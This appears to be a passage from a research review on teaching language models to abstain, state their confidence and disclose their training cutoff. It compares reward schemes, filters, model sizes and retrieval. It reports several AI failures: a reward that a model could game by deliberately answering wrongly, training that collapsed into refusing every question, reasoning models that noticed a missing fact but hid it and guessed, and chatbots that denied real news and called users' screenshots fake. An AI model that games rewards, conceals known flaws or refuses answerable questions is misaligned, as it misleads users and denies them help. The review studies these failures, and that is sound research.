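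This reward favors guessing over admitting ignorance when a question is answerable. A wrong answer earns 0 and an admission of ignorance earns −1, so a model that has never heard of Lindqvist scores higher by inventing a name. The reward teaches the model to notice faults in a question rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

Rewarding explanations is more useful for disclosure. A program that checks only for a name gives no credit for extra information, but here 0.7 of the 1 point depends on saying why the model can't answer. The worked examples had a larger effect than this reward. With both, the final model correctly explained 55% of unanswerable questions. Removing the 0.7 points lowered that to 50%, while removing the worked examples lowered it to 8.5%.

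### Rewards for stated confidence

A reward for abstaining builds one answer threshold into the model. A developer can instead train the model to state a probability with every answer and leave the threshold to whoever uses it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this by subtracting a squared error, called the Brier score, from the usual reward:

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)².

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right. The expected penalty is 0.2(1 − *q*)² + 0.8*q*², which gives these results:

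| Stated confidence | Expected penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 0.65 | −0.45 |

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The choice of *q* affects only the first term, which is zero when *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the model also gains by giving answers that are more likely to be right.

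Other penalties can reward honest confidence and still discourage correct answers. The logarithmic penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, is also lowest on average when the model states its confidence honestly. But an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would score an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. If it deliberately gave a wrong answer and stated a confidence of zero, it would score 0. The deliberate wrong answer would score higher on average whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. This can't happen with the squared error, because an honest model whose answer has probability *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, which is never negative.

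Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, recommend giving correctness more weight in the reward than the squared error of the model's confidence. With equal weights, a model whose chance *p* of being right is close to zero gains almost nothing from a small improvement, because *p*² is nearly flat there. They gave correctness double weight and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on TriviaQA and PopQA questions. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of its confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version reached 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05.

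Accuracy and squared error both improved, but much of the improvement in squared error may simply reflect the higher accuracy. If both figures cover the same questions, a model that was right 69% of the time and always stated 69% confidence would have a squared error of about 0.21. The smaller model did no better than that, so its overall score doesn't show that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Che and colleagues used a simple classifier to read confidence from the model's internal activity, and did not test whether the model could state it reliably in words.

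### How training can end in constant abstention

Granite's refusal of every exam question exemplifies a failure that Che and colleagues analyse mathematically. This failure can start when answering every question would lose points on average. In one of their simulations, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and a wrong answer loses 4.5 points. Answering an easy question earns an average of 0.45 points, and answering a hard one loses an average of 3.4, so the model should answer only the easy half. But it starts by answering nearly everything, which loses about 1.5 points per question, so abstaining on everything would be a large improvement.

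A model doesn't have a separate switch for each question. The same parameters affect whether it answers easy and hard ones, so the strong push against answering hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers and *v* the internal score that determines it, with *a* = 1/(1 + exp(−*v*)). For one question, training pushes *v* by an amount proportional to

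*a*(1 − *a*) × [*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) − β(*v* − *v*₀)],

where *c* is the cost of a wrong answer. The last term comes from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose score was *v*₀. Developers rely on it to stop the model from drifting too far.

The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies everything in the brackets. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. By then the model answers so rarely that it almost never earns the points available on easy questions, and the pull toward its starting behaviour has shrunk by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.5 toward zero, so a developer who watches only that figure sees steady improvement.

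Che and colleagues reproduced the failure in real models. They made the model choose between answering and refusing with the first token of its reply, and tracked 500 questions it usually got right. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering those questions fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed only the rewards for the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%.

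The 7-billion-parameter model initially answered only about half the questions it could, and it collapsed just as fast. It recovered after more than 6,000 steps, long after most developers would have stopped training, but this was a single run.

A common step in the training algorithm can also cancel the penalty the developer chose. Many developers take the difference between each reply's reward and the group average, then divide it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one gives a wrong answer that loses *c* points. The wrong answer is 7*c*/8 below the average, and the standard deviation is *c*√7/8, so dividing gives −√7, or about −2.6, whatever the value of *c*. If the one answer is right instead, it gets +2.6. Once answers are rare, the model therefore learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if a penalty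 of 4.5 was meant to set the threshold at 82%.

The exam results fit this account. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right, and its abstentions jumped when the threshold reached 50%. Qwen got 67.5% right, slightly above the highest threshold of 65%, and never collapsed. Che and colleagues think TruthRL avoids the problem because its penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and because its training questions may be easy enough that answering all of them doesn't lose points.

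The second reason can't explain one of Zhang and colleagues' results. On PopQA, the original Qwen2.5-7B got 53% wrong even among the 37% of questions it was most confident about, so answering everything would have lost points under TruthRL's rewards. Yet the trained model answered 20% of the questions and got 71% of those right. This may be because Zhang and colleagues let their models reason before deciding, whereas Che and colleagues required a decision in the first token. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test refusals in free text.

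Zhang and colleagues found that changing the reward for admitting ignorance gave them little control over how often models answered. Raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the confidence a model needs before answering from 25% to 75%, but in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. In another series of runs, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question at a reward of −1 and far fewer at −0.9, but raising the reward further made little difference.

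### Checking answers instead of retraining the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. Their simplest filter prompts the original model to judge whether its own answer is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". It converts the result into a calibrated probability, using 500 TriviaQA questions set aside for calibration, and shows the answer only if that probability is above the threshold. The researchers also trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 of the original model's answers to TriviaQA questions.

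The table shows averages for thresholds of 65% and 85%. The score is positive only if the answers given are right often enough to justify answering.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong when answered | NQ-Open: score | Answered | Wrong when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 | 57% | 74% |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | +0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 | 10% | 49% |
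| Calibrated filter | +0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 | 11% | 64% |
| Trained judge | +0.042 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 | 10% | 43% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

Training the model to abstain worked far better than stating the threshold in a prompt, but it didn't clearly beat the filter. The best variant scored lower than the filter on TriviaQA and slightly higher on NQ-Open, and results varied considerably between runs. The trained judge did best on both datasets. Its three training runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

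Terven and colleagues leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning can teach abstention. They used only 504 questions in each run, and when none of the model's eight replies to a question abstains, changing the threshold lowers every reward equally and doesn't affect what the model learns. Automatic grading also made the methods look worse than they were, because it required an exact match with a listed answer. A reviewer who checked 150 replies accepted 40 that the grading program had marked wrong.

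Zhang and colleagues found a clearer benefit from abstention training, using 5,000 to 10,000 training questions per set. They adjusted a filter on the original models until it answered as many questions as TruthRL did. Matching the answer rates matters because a model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions. At equal answer rates, TruthRL's error rate averaged 27%, compared with 31% for the filter.

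But TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, not better decisions about when to abstain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the strongest filter asks the model each question ten more times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. It matched TruthRL at withholding wrong answers, since about 84% of what each withheld had been wrong. But a filter can't correct the answers it lets through, while training can. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and both methods withhold 30 answers, 25 of them wrong. The filter leaves 15 errors. If abstention training also corrects 4 of those, 11 remain.

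If the gain comes from better answers, a developer can train for accuracy and add a filter afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this by giving a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, then training a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether each answer was right. The table shows average error rates among answered questions, with each row matched to the answer rate of the abstention-trained models. UCPO, a more recent variant, adjusts the incentive to abstain during training.

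| Abstention method | Abstention training | Classifier on original model | Classifier after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Accuracy training combined with a classifier won 17 of 27 comparisons against TruthRL and two other abstention rewards. Its advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where its error rate was 5 points lower. On the other two models, its error rate was 0.3 points higher. A developer might still prefer it when the two approaches are equally accurate, because changing the classifier's threshold takes no retraining.

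A filter can stop a model partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a small classifier to estimate the chance of success after each token, and stop the model when that estimate falls too low. Microsoft's Phi-3 normally got 16% of difficult maths problems right. When the classifier stopped it on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% with simpler stopping rules.

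### Questions from after the cutoff

None of these experiments set out to teach a model how to handle questions about events after its cutoff. Their main question sets are older than the models. TriviaQA dates from 2017, Natural Questions from 2019 and PopQA from 2023, while Qwen2.5 came out in 2024 and Qwen3 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues used all three sets for training, including for their versions of R-Tuning and TruthRL. Che and colleagues used two of them, and Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA alone. Jha and colleagues used exam questions and maths problems. Liang and colleagues drew their worked examples from twelve parts of AbstentionBench, but not from FreshQA, the part about changing facts.

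*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) comes closer by training models to abstain on time-sensitive questions. Each question can come with a passage or with facts extracted from one, and the model should reply "No Answer" if the question is unanswerable. If a passage lists a footballer's clubs up to 2010 and the question asks about 2015, the model can learn to compare the two dates. To disclose its cutoff, it would have to compare the question's date with the end of its own training data, which the passage doesn't give.

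Abstention training could still help with events the model has never heard of, because it recalls little or nothing about them, as with obscure facts. Liang and colleagues found some transfer of this kind. Although they did not train their model on PopQA, it abstained on 61% of that dataset's unanswerable questions, up from 36%, while needless abstentions rose from 9% to 12%. The improvement did not extend to MMLU, where the abstention rate on unanswerable questions stayed at about 15%.

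There is less reason to expect this training to help with stale answers, because a model may recall them as well as current ones. Old reference answers could make the problem worse. If an answer has changed since someone compiled the question set, the grading program rewards the old answer and marks the current one wrong, and a filter fitted to those grades learns to approve the old one.

Filters can also become unreliable when the subject matter changes. Terven and colleagues calibrated theirs on TriviaQA and used it unchanged on NQ-Open. At a threshold of 65%, no more than about 35% of the answers it let through should have been wrong, but 63% were. Questions about recent events could make the calibration just as inaccurate, and a developer would need questions from after the cutoff to test for this.

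A training set for cutoff disclosure could use paired questions, like the answerable and unanswerable maths problems Liang and colleagues used. Each pair would ask the same question with a different current date in the system prompt. If the date is June 2025, the model should just name Lindqvist, but if it is September 2026, the model should also say that its information ends in June 2025. The developer could reserve part of the reward for that explanation, as Liang and colleagues do, and include questions about facts that never change so that the model doesn't learn to mention its cutoff in every answer. The developer would also need to update the dates for each new model.

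## Model size compared with post-training

A larger model might give fewer wrong answers than a smaller one because it can answer more questions correctly, because it better distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't, or because it discloses uncertainty more readily. An error count doesn't separate these causes. Suppose a small model can answer 30 of 100 questions and a large one can answer 60, and each responds "I don't know" to half of the questions it can't answer. The small model gives 35 wrong answers and the large one gives 20, even though the large model is no more likely to respond "I don't know" to a question it can't answer.

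Larger models have more knowledge. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 averaged 1.11 out of 2 in its best-known period, compared with 0.36 for the 4-billion-parameter version.

Early evidence also suggests that larger models are better at judging their own answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found, according to Kirichenko and colleagues, that the right prompt can get a model to give a probability that its answer is correct, and that this probability becomes better calibrated as models grow. But a model can have a good estimate of its accuracy and still not disclose it in ordinary replies, when nobody has asked for it.

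### Llama models of different sizes

AbstentionBench, from Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta, tests how models respond when they aren't asked for a probability. It uses 20 datasets, chosen from a shortlist of 82, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. The unanswerable questions may have no known answer ("Which country will host 2050 Olympics?"), rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, leave out a necessary fact, have an unclear meaning, or concern something that may have changed since training. The researchers made some of the unanswerable maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

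The table shows abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, averaged across the datasets. Every model in it started from a Llama 3.1 base model. Tülu 3 is a post-training recipe from Ai2, which released a checkpoint from each stage.

| Post-training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44% | 49% | – |
| Meta's own | 66% | 64% | 68% |
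| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% | – |
| Tülu 3, after preference optimisation | 53% | 67% | – |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 51% | 66% | – |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude from Meta's versions of the models that scale has almost no effect on abstention. A model about 50 times larger had an abstention rate only 2 percentage points higher. Meta's post-training raised abstention recall by 22 points in the smallest model and 15 points in the 70-billion-parameter one.

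The Tülu results complicate that conclusion. Increasing the Tülu model's size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raises recall from 51% to 66%. Keeping the smaller size but switching to Meta's post-training also raises it to 66%. Making both changes gives 64%, which is no better than making either one alone. A larger model may compensate for training that does less to teach abstention. Post-training as a whole mattered more than size in these models, but the choice between these two recipes mattered no more than the choice between these two sizes.

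Each stage of Tülu's training also affected recall differently. Supervised fine-tuning raised recall by 8 points in the larger model but left it almost unchanged in the smaller one, where improvements on most kinds of question offset a sharp fall on questions with missing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning examples included few such questions. Preference optimisation raised recall by 10 points at both sizes, even though it made the models in Moon's experiments more overconfident. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on maths and on instructions that a program could check, then lowered recall by 1 or 2 points. Tülu's training data included part of CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources, which may have raised the models' scores.

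Grading errors probably make some differences between models look smaller than they are. The grader, another Llama model, recognised 83% of the abstentions that people had labelled. Its published accuracy and precision imply that it mistook about 9% of ordinary answers for abstentions. If it made these errors equally often for every model, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as about 7. That reduction is too small to explain why Meta's 8- and 405-billion-parameter models scored so similarly. The grader's input also included whether the model was supposed to abstain, which might have influenced its decisions.

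### Questions whose answers have changed

The stale-data questions come from FreshQA and from the part of CoCoNot about time-sensitive facts. A warning about the cutoff counts as an abstention, so the scores come close to measuring cutoff disclosure. When asked for the current audience score of the latest season of *The Rings of Power*, Qwen 2.5 32B replied that its last update was in September 2023 and suggested checking the Rotten Tomatoes website. OLMo 7B did much worse when asked which president, anywhere in the world, had most recently lost a re-election bid. It answered "President Hillary Clinton".

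Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model abstained on 95% of the stale-data questions it should decline, so a larger model could do only slightly better. But the result depends heavily on which questions are used. In a shorter version of the benchmark, with 100 questions per dataset, the same model abstained on 74%.

Post-training also made the smaller Tülu model decline more stale-data questions that the benchmark labels as answerable, which lowered its precision. Kirichenko and colleagues call this over-abstention, but some of it may be justified. They compared the FreshQA answers of 28 October 2024 with those of 18 December 2024 and labelled a question as unanswerable only if its answer changed in those seven weeks. Llama 3.1 has a stated cutoff of December 2023. If an answer changed in June 2024, the model is likely to know only the old one, but the question is still labelled as answerable, so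 sensibly declining it lowers the model's precision.

Among the models tested, those that answered more FreshQA questions correctly tended to abstain less often on the ones whose answers had changed. On maths problems with missing information, however, the more accurate models tended to abstain more often.

### Recognising a problem and answering anyway

Training a model to reason at length had a much larger effect than model size did. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from.

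| Model pair | Recall before reasoning training | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% | 46% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 | 71% | 43% | 75% | 80% |

The paper's headline figure is a 24% average drop in abstention, which matches the average of these two falls in percentage points. Relative to the models' earlier abstentions, the falls were 30% and 39%. Ravikumar also points out that the figure is based on only two pairs.

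These drops don't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made its model by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output, and s1.1 was also fine-tuned on reasoning. Recall fell by only 1 or 2 points in the Tülu models, where the researchers could isolate the reinforcement-learning stage. Not all reasoning models abstain so rarely. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66%, about the same as Meta's Llama assistants.

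The reasoning models often identified a flaw in the question in their reasoning but did not disclose it in their final answer. One question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall, but leaves out the ladder's length and the speed of its base. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing. It then tried several lengths, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and answered 6√2 without mentioning the missing information. The grader found many more expressions of uncertainty when it could read the reasoning as well as the final answer.

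Giving models more time to reason didn't consistently make them abstain more often on unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues made s1.1 answer after 512 to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Longer reasoning raised its accuracy, but abstention stayed the same on one set of unanswerable maths problems and fell on another. o1 abstained on 78% of unanswerable science questions at its default reasoning setting, 63% at the low setting and 60% at the high one.

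*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested six pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned that a question might lack necessary information and asked the model to abstain if so. The reasoning versions still had a larger gap than their counterparts between how well they answered and how well they abstained. They needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but kept reasoning afterward. In a separate experiment, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

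The researchers then tried to correct this with reinforcement learning. For unanswerable questions, their reward was

0.5 + 0.5 × *correct* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *correct* is 1 if the model rightly abstains and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and *k* is the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model notices the gap in its fifth sentence. If it writes 15 more before abstaining, it earns about 0.63. If it abstains after one more, it earns about 0.92.

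Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average according to the paper's summary, or by 17.5 percentage points according to its results section. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler reward for responding correctly, whether by answering or abstaining, also improved abstention.

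These gains may not extend to very different questions, because the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, which is probably a much higher share than in normal use.

### The gap between two Gemma models

The clearest evidence that size matters comes from the news questions. Gemma 3 27B refused 46.1% of questions about events after its measured cutoff, while Gemma 3 4B refused 12.6%. Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more likely to invent answers about recent events. The table compares Gemma with five other model families from their results. Some developers don't publish parameter counts but sell these models as smaller and larger versions.

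| Smaller and larger model | Refused after cutoff: smaller | Larger | Refused, all questions: smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B and 27B | 13% | 46% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-20B and 120B | 28% | 32% | 15% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 81% | 86% | 55% | 43% |
| Amazon Nova Lite and Pro | 86% | 91% | 72% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 96% | 99% | 57% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Opus | 97% | 96% | 74% | 52% |

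In every family except Gemma, the two models' refusal rates after the cutoff differ by no more than 5 percentage points. Across all the questions, the smaller model refused more often in four of the six families, as one would expect if smaller models can answer fewer questions and refuse those they can't. The developer matters much more than size in these results. Llama 3.1 8B refused 81% of questions after its cutoff, compared with 32% for GPT-OSS-120B, which has 15 times as many parameters.

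A comparison of two models of the same size supports the same conclusion. Llama 3.1 70B refused 86% of questions about events after its cutoff, and Llama 3.3 70B refused 96%, although the two have the same parameter count, stated cutoff and measured cutoff. This 10-point difference is twice the difference between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

Even the Gemma result doesn't isolate the effect of size. The measured cutoff was January 2024 for the smaller model and May 2024 for the larger, so the two refusal rates were measured on different questions. Models released under one name can also differ in how much text their developer trained them on, how it chose their fine-tuning examples, and how long it ran reinforcement learning. A developer might train a small model to imitate a larger one, including the larger one's confident answers to questions the small model can't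 answer.

Using identical fine-tuning examples wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same 100 questions, each paired with the right answer. If the large model already knows 80 of the answers and the small one knows 40, the large model is trained to answer 20 questions it doesn't know, and the small one 60. The same examples could therefore teach the small model to guess far more often. The developer could instead label each model's own mistakes "I don't know", so that the labels match what each model knows, but then the two models would no longer be trained on the same examples.

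### The same training at three sizes

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Li, Zhou and colleagues applied the same five training recipes to Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, then tested the trained models on AbstentionBench without telling them they could abstain.

In the standard recipe, the models trained on about 9,500 worked maths solutions, then on maths problems using reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The other recipes changed or added to this one. The researchers' own method, cognitive pairwise training, starts by teaching the model to judge which of two attempts at the same problem has the more trustworthy reasoning, using judgements from a much larger model. The table shows abstention recall.

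| Training recipe | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.2% | 47.3% | 45.2% |
| About 80,000 worked solutions | 53.6% | 52.6% | 49.8% |
| Preference optimisation added | 41.0% | 44.6% | 48.5% |
| Reinforcement learning for abstention added | 48.2% | 50.5% | 47.2% |
| Cognitive pairwise training added | 49.9% | 52.9% | 51.8% |
| Average | 47.2% | 49.6% | 48.5% |

Average recall differed by about 7 points between recipes but by only about 2 points between model sizes. Under the standard recipe, maths accuracy rose from 54% in the smallest model to 67% in the largest. Increasing size therefore greatly improved maths, the skill the models were practising, but did much less for their readiness to abstain.

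There were exceptions to the average pattern. With preference optimisation, recall rose by 7.5 points from the smallest model to the largest, while with 80,000 worked solutions it fell by 3.8. The pattern also changed when Li and colleagues told the models to abstain if necessary. Recall under the standard recipe was then 63.4% at 4 billion parameters and 49.9% at 14 billion, but with cognitive pairwise training it stayed between 61% and 63% at all three sizes.

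Reinforcement learning on maths lowered recall less in larger models. Under the standard recipe, recall fell by 3.8 points at 4 billion parameters, 3.3 at 8 billion and 2.0 at 14 billion. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 17.2 points, but it belongs to another family and was weaker at maths from the start. Cognitive pairwise training reduced the drop in recall at every size.

Li and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and concluded that size has a limited effect on abstention between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The Olmo model adds little support for that conclusion, because it comes from a different family and was not trained with the reinforcement learning on maths.

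They give two possible reasons for the weak effect. Abstention may not depend much on model size, or incorrect labels in AbstentionBench may hide an improvement. Incorrect labels are a serious problem because a capable model can lose points for answering correctly. For example, if 20 of 100 questions labelled unanswerable actually have answers, a model that answers those 20 correctly would be marked wrong on all of them.

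| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on the 80 unanswerable questions | 48 | 56 |
| Abstains on the 20 mislabelled questions | 12 | 4 |
| Measured recall | 60% | 60% |
| True recall | 60% | 70% |

This invented example shows how the problem could arise. The large model is better at both recognising unanswerable questions and answering the mislabelled ones, but its measured recall is no higher. Incorrect labels can't easily explain the sharp falls after reasoning training, though, because the two reasoning models also abstained less on maths problems with necessary information deliberately removed.

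### Knowing more and guessing less

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge separately from guessing. It asks factual questions about academic and professional subjects, with no search tool. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate, as *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines it, is how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. The calculation is

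hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions).

An overall index, the one Ravikumar cites, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

The most accurate models do not have the lowest hallucination rates. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy, at 65%, while MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A very small model can achieve that rate by declining to answer almost every question. If it knew only 5% of the answers, it would give about one wrong answer per 100 questions but be of little use.

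Fable 5's index was 43, which implies that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. It failed to answer 35% correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 63% (22 out of 35). In June, *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) had quoted a rate of 48% for the same model. The company tests some models at several settings, which may account for the difference.

The blog post uses other hallucination rates to argue against building larger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, had a rate of 28%. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. If both figures apply to the same setting, it gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. These examples show that a large, knowledgeable model can still guess at most of what it doesn't know, but not that size causes guessing, because the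 models come from different developers with different training.

Artificial Analysis (2025) made a similar distinction when it launched the benchmark. It suggested that Grok 4's top accuracy might come from the model's reported 3 trillion parameters and the computing power used to train it, and it attributed Anthropic's lead on the overall index to a low hallucination rate.

The index alone doesn't show how often a model guesses. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model led a newer version of the benchmark with an index of 54, and calls the model the least likely to hallucinate. But a model could get that index with 70% right and 16% wrong, which is a hallucination rate of 53%, or with 60% right and 6% wrong, which is a rate of 15%.

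Models with similar size and knowledge can differ widely in how often they guess. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests whether models can accurately describe people, places and other subjects. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a matching description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated 30% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, so Llama abstained on about 31% of questions and Gemma on less than 3%. By the AA-Omniscience measure, their hallucination rates would be 49% and 96%. Because the models are similar in size and breadth of knowledge, the remaining explanation for the gap is how their developers trained them, although pre-training and post-training could both have contributed.

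The same model can also behave differently on different tests. GPT-OSS-20B declined to answer 56% of the KGHaluBench questions but 15% of Pęzik and colleagues' news questions. A ranking from one test may not predict what a model does when someone asks about a new law or a recent election.

### An experiment to separate the two effects

A clean test would vary size and post-training independently. Researchers could pre-train models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters on the same documents, in the same order and with the same cutoff. They would then make copies of each base model and fine-tune them in one of three ways:

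- on questions that all have answers, with no examples of abstention;
- on the same questions for every model, with the same ones labelled "I don't know";
- on the same questions, with "I don't know" assigned according to each model's own mistakes.

The second and third sets should contain the same share of abstentions, so that a small model doesn't learn to decline more just because it made more mistakes. Half the copies would then go through reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. That makes 18 combinations, or 54 models if the researchers run each post-training procedure three times to measure chance variation. Only the three base models would need expensive pre-training.

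The researchers would test each of the three possible effects of size separately.

| What might change | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Require an answer to every question and count the correct ones |
| Judgement of its own answers | Ask for a confidence in each answer, then check how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one |
| Disclosure | Ask the questions again in an ordinary conversation and count abstentions, hedges and mentions of the cutoff |

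A fair comparison of disclosure would use questions that both the small and the large model got wrong when required to answer. Otherwise the large model could seem more honest because it had fewer gaps to admit. The comparison would also count how often each model needlessly declined to answer questions that both had got right. Some questions should concern facts that changed after the cutoff, with the current date in the system prompt.

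If size itself improves disclosure, the larger models should admit more of these shared gaps under every kind of post-training. If post-training matters more, changing the examples should affect disclosure more than changing the size. The Tülu results suggest a third possibility, that size helps a great deal when the examples teach abstention poorly but very little when they teach it well.

A cheaper version could start from the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Ai2 has already applied the Tülu recipe to both, so researchers would mainly need to add the relabelled examples and repeat the runs. The results could show whether Tülu's 15-point gap shrinks when each model learns from its own mistakes, though two sizes are too few to show whether an effect levels off.

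## How retrieval corrects stale answers, and where it fails

Training can teach a model to admit that its information may be old, but the model still lacks the newer information. Retrieval grounding supplies that information by fetching documents when someone asks a question and adding them to the prompt, so the model can base its answer on them. The model's parameters and cutoff don't change.

Suppose again that a model's data ends in June 2025, and in September 2026 someone asks who chairs the national rail regulator. This time, Tomas Ek (another invented name) replaced Maria Lindqvist in December 2025. To name Ek, the model and the software around it have to recognise that the answer may have changed, decide to search, write a query, rank the results, judge whether they answer the question, and choose between the names they find and the one the model remembers. A mistake at any of these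 steps can lead the model to name Lindqvist instead. The reply should also give the date of the evidence.

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this approach, introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 hand-written questions. According to *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), *FreshLLMs* showed that even leading commercial search systems often gave wrong answers because of outdated information. *HoH* also follows *FreshLLMs* in putting the current date in the prompt.

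Web search helps newer models a lot, but some more than others. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts, with and without web search. The table shows accuracy on the 49 questions that came from FreshQA.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
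| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 86% |

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B are about the same size, but search raised Gemma's accuracy by 6 percentage points and Qwen's by 27. Each question counts for 2 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

### The chatbots that denied Maduro's capture

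On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that contrary claims probably came from misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google did not make this mistake.

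*La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, reports that ChatGPT's denials lasted most of the day. When some users showed it screenshots of the news, it called them fake, much as Gemini 3 had done with Karpathy's articles. But Marcus no longer got the error when he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about Wired's test.

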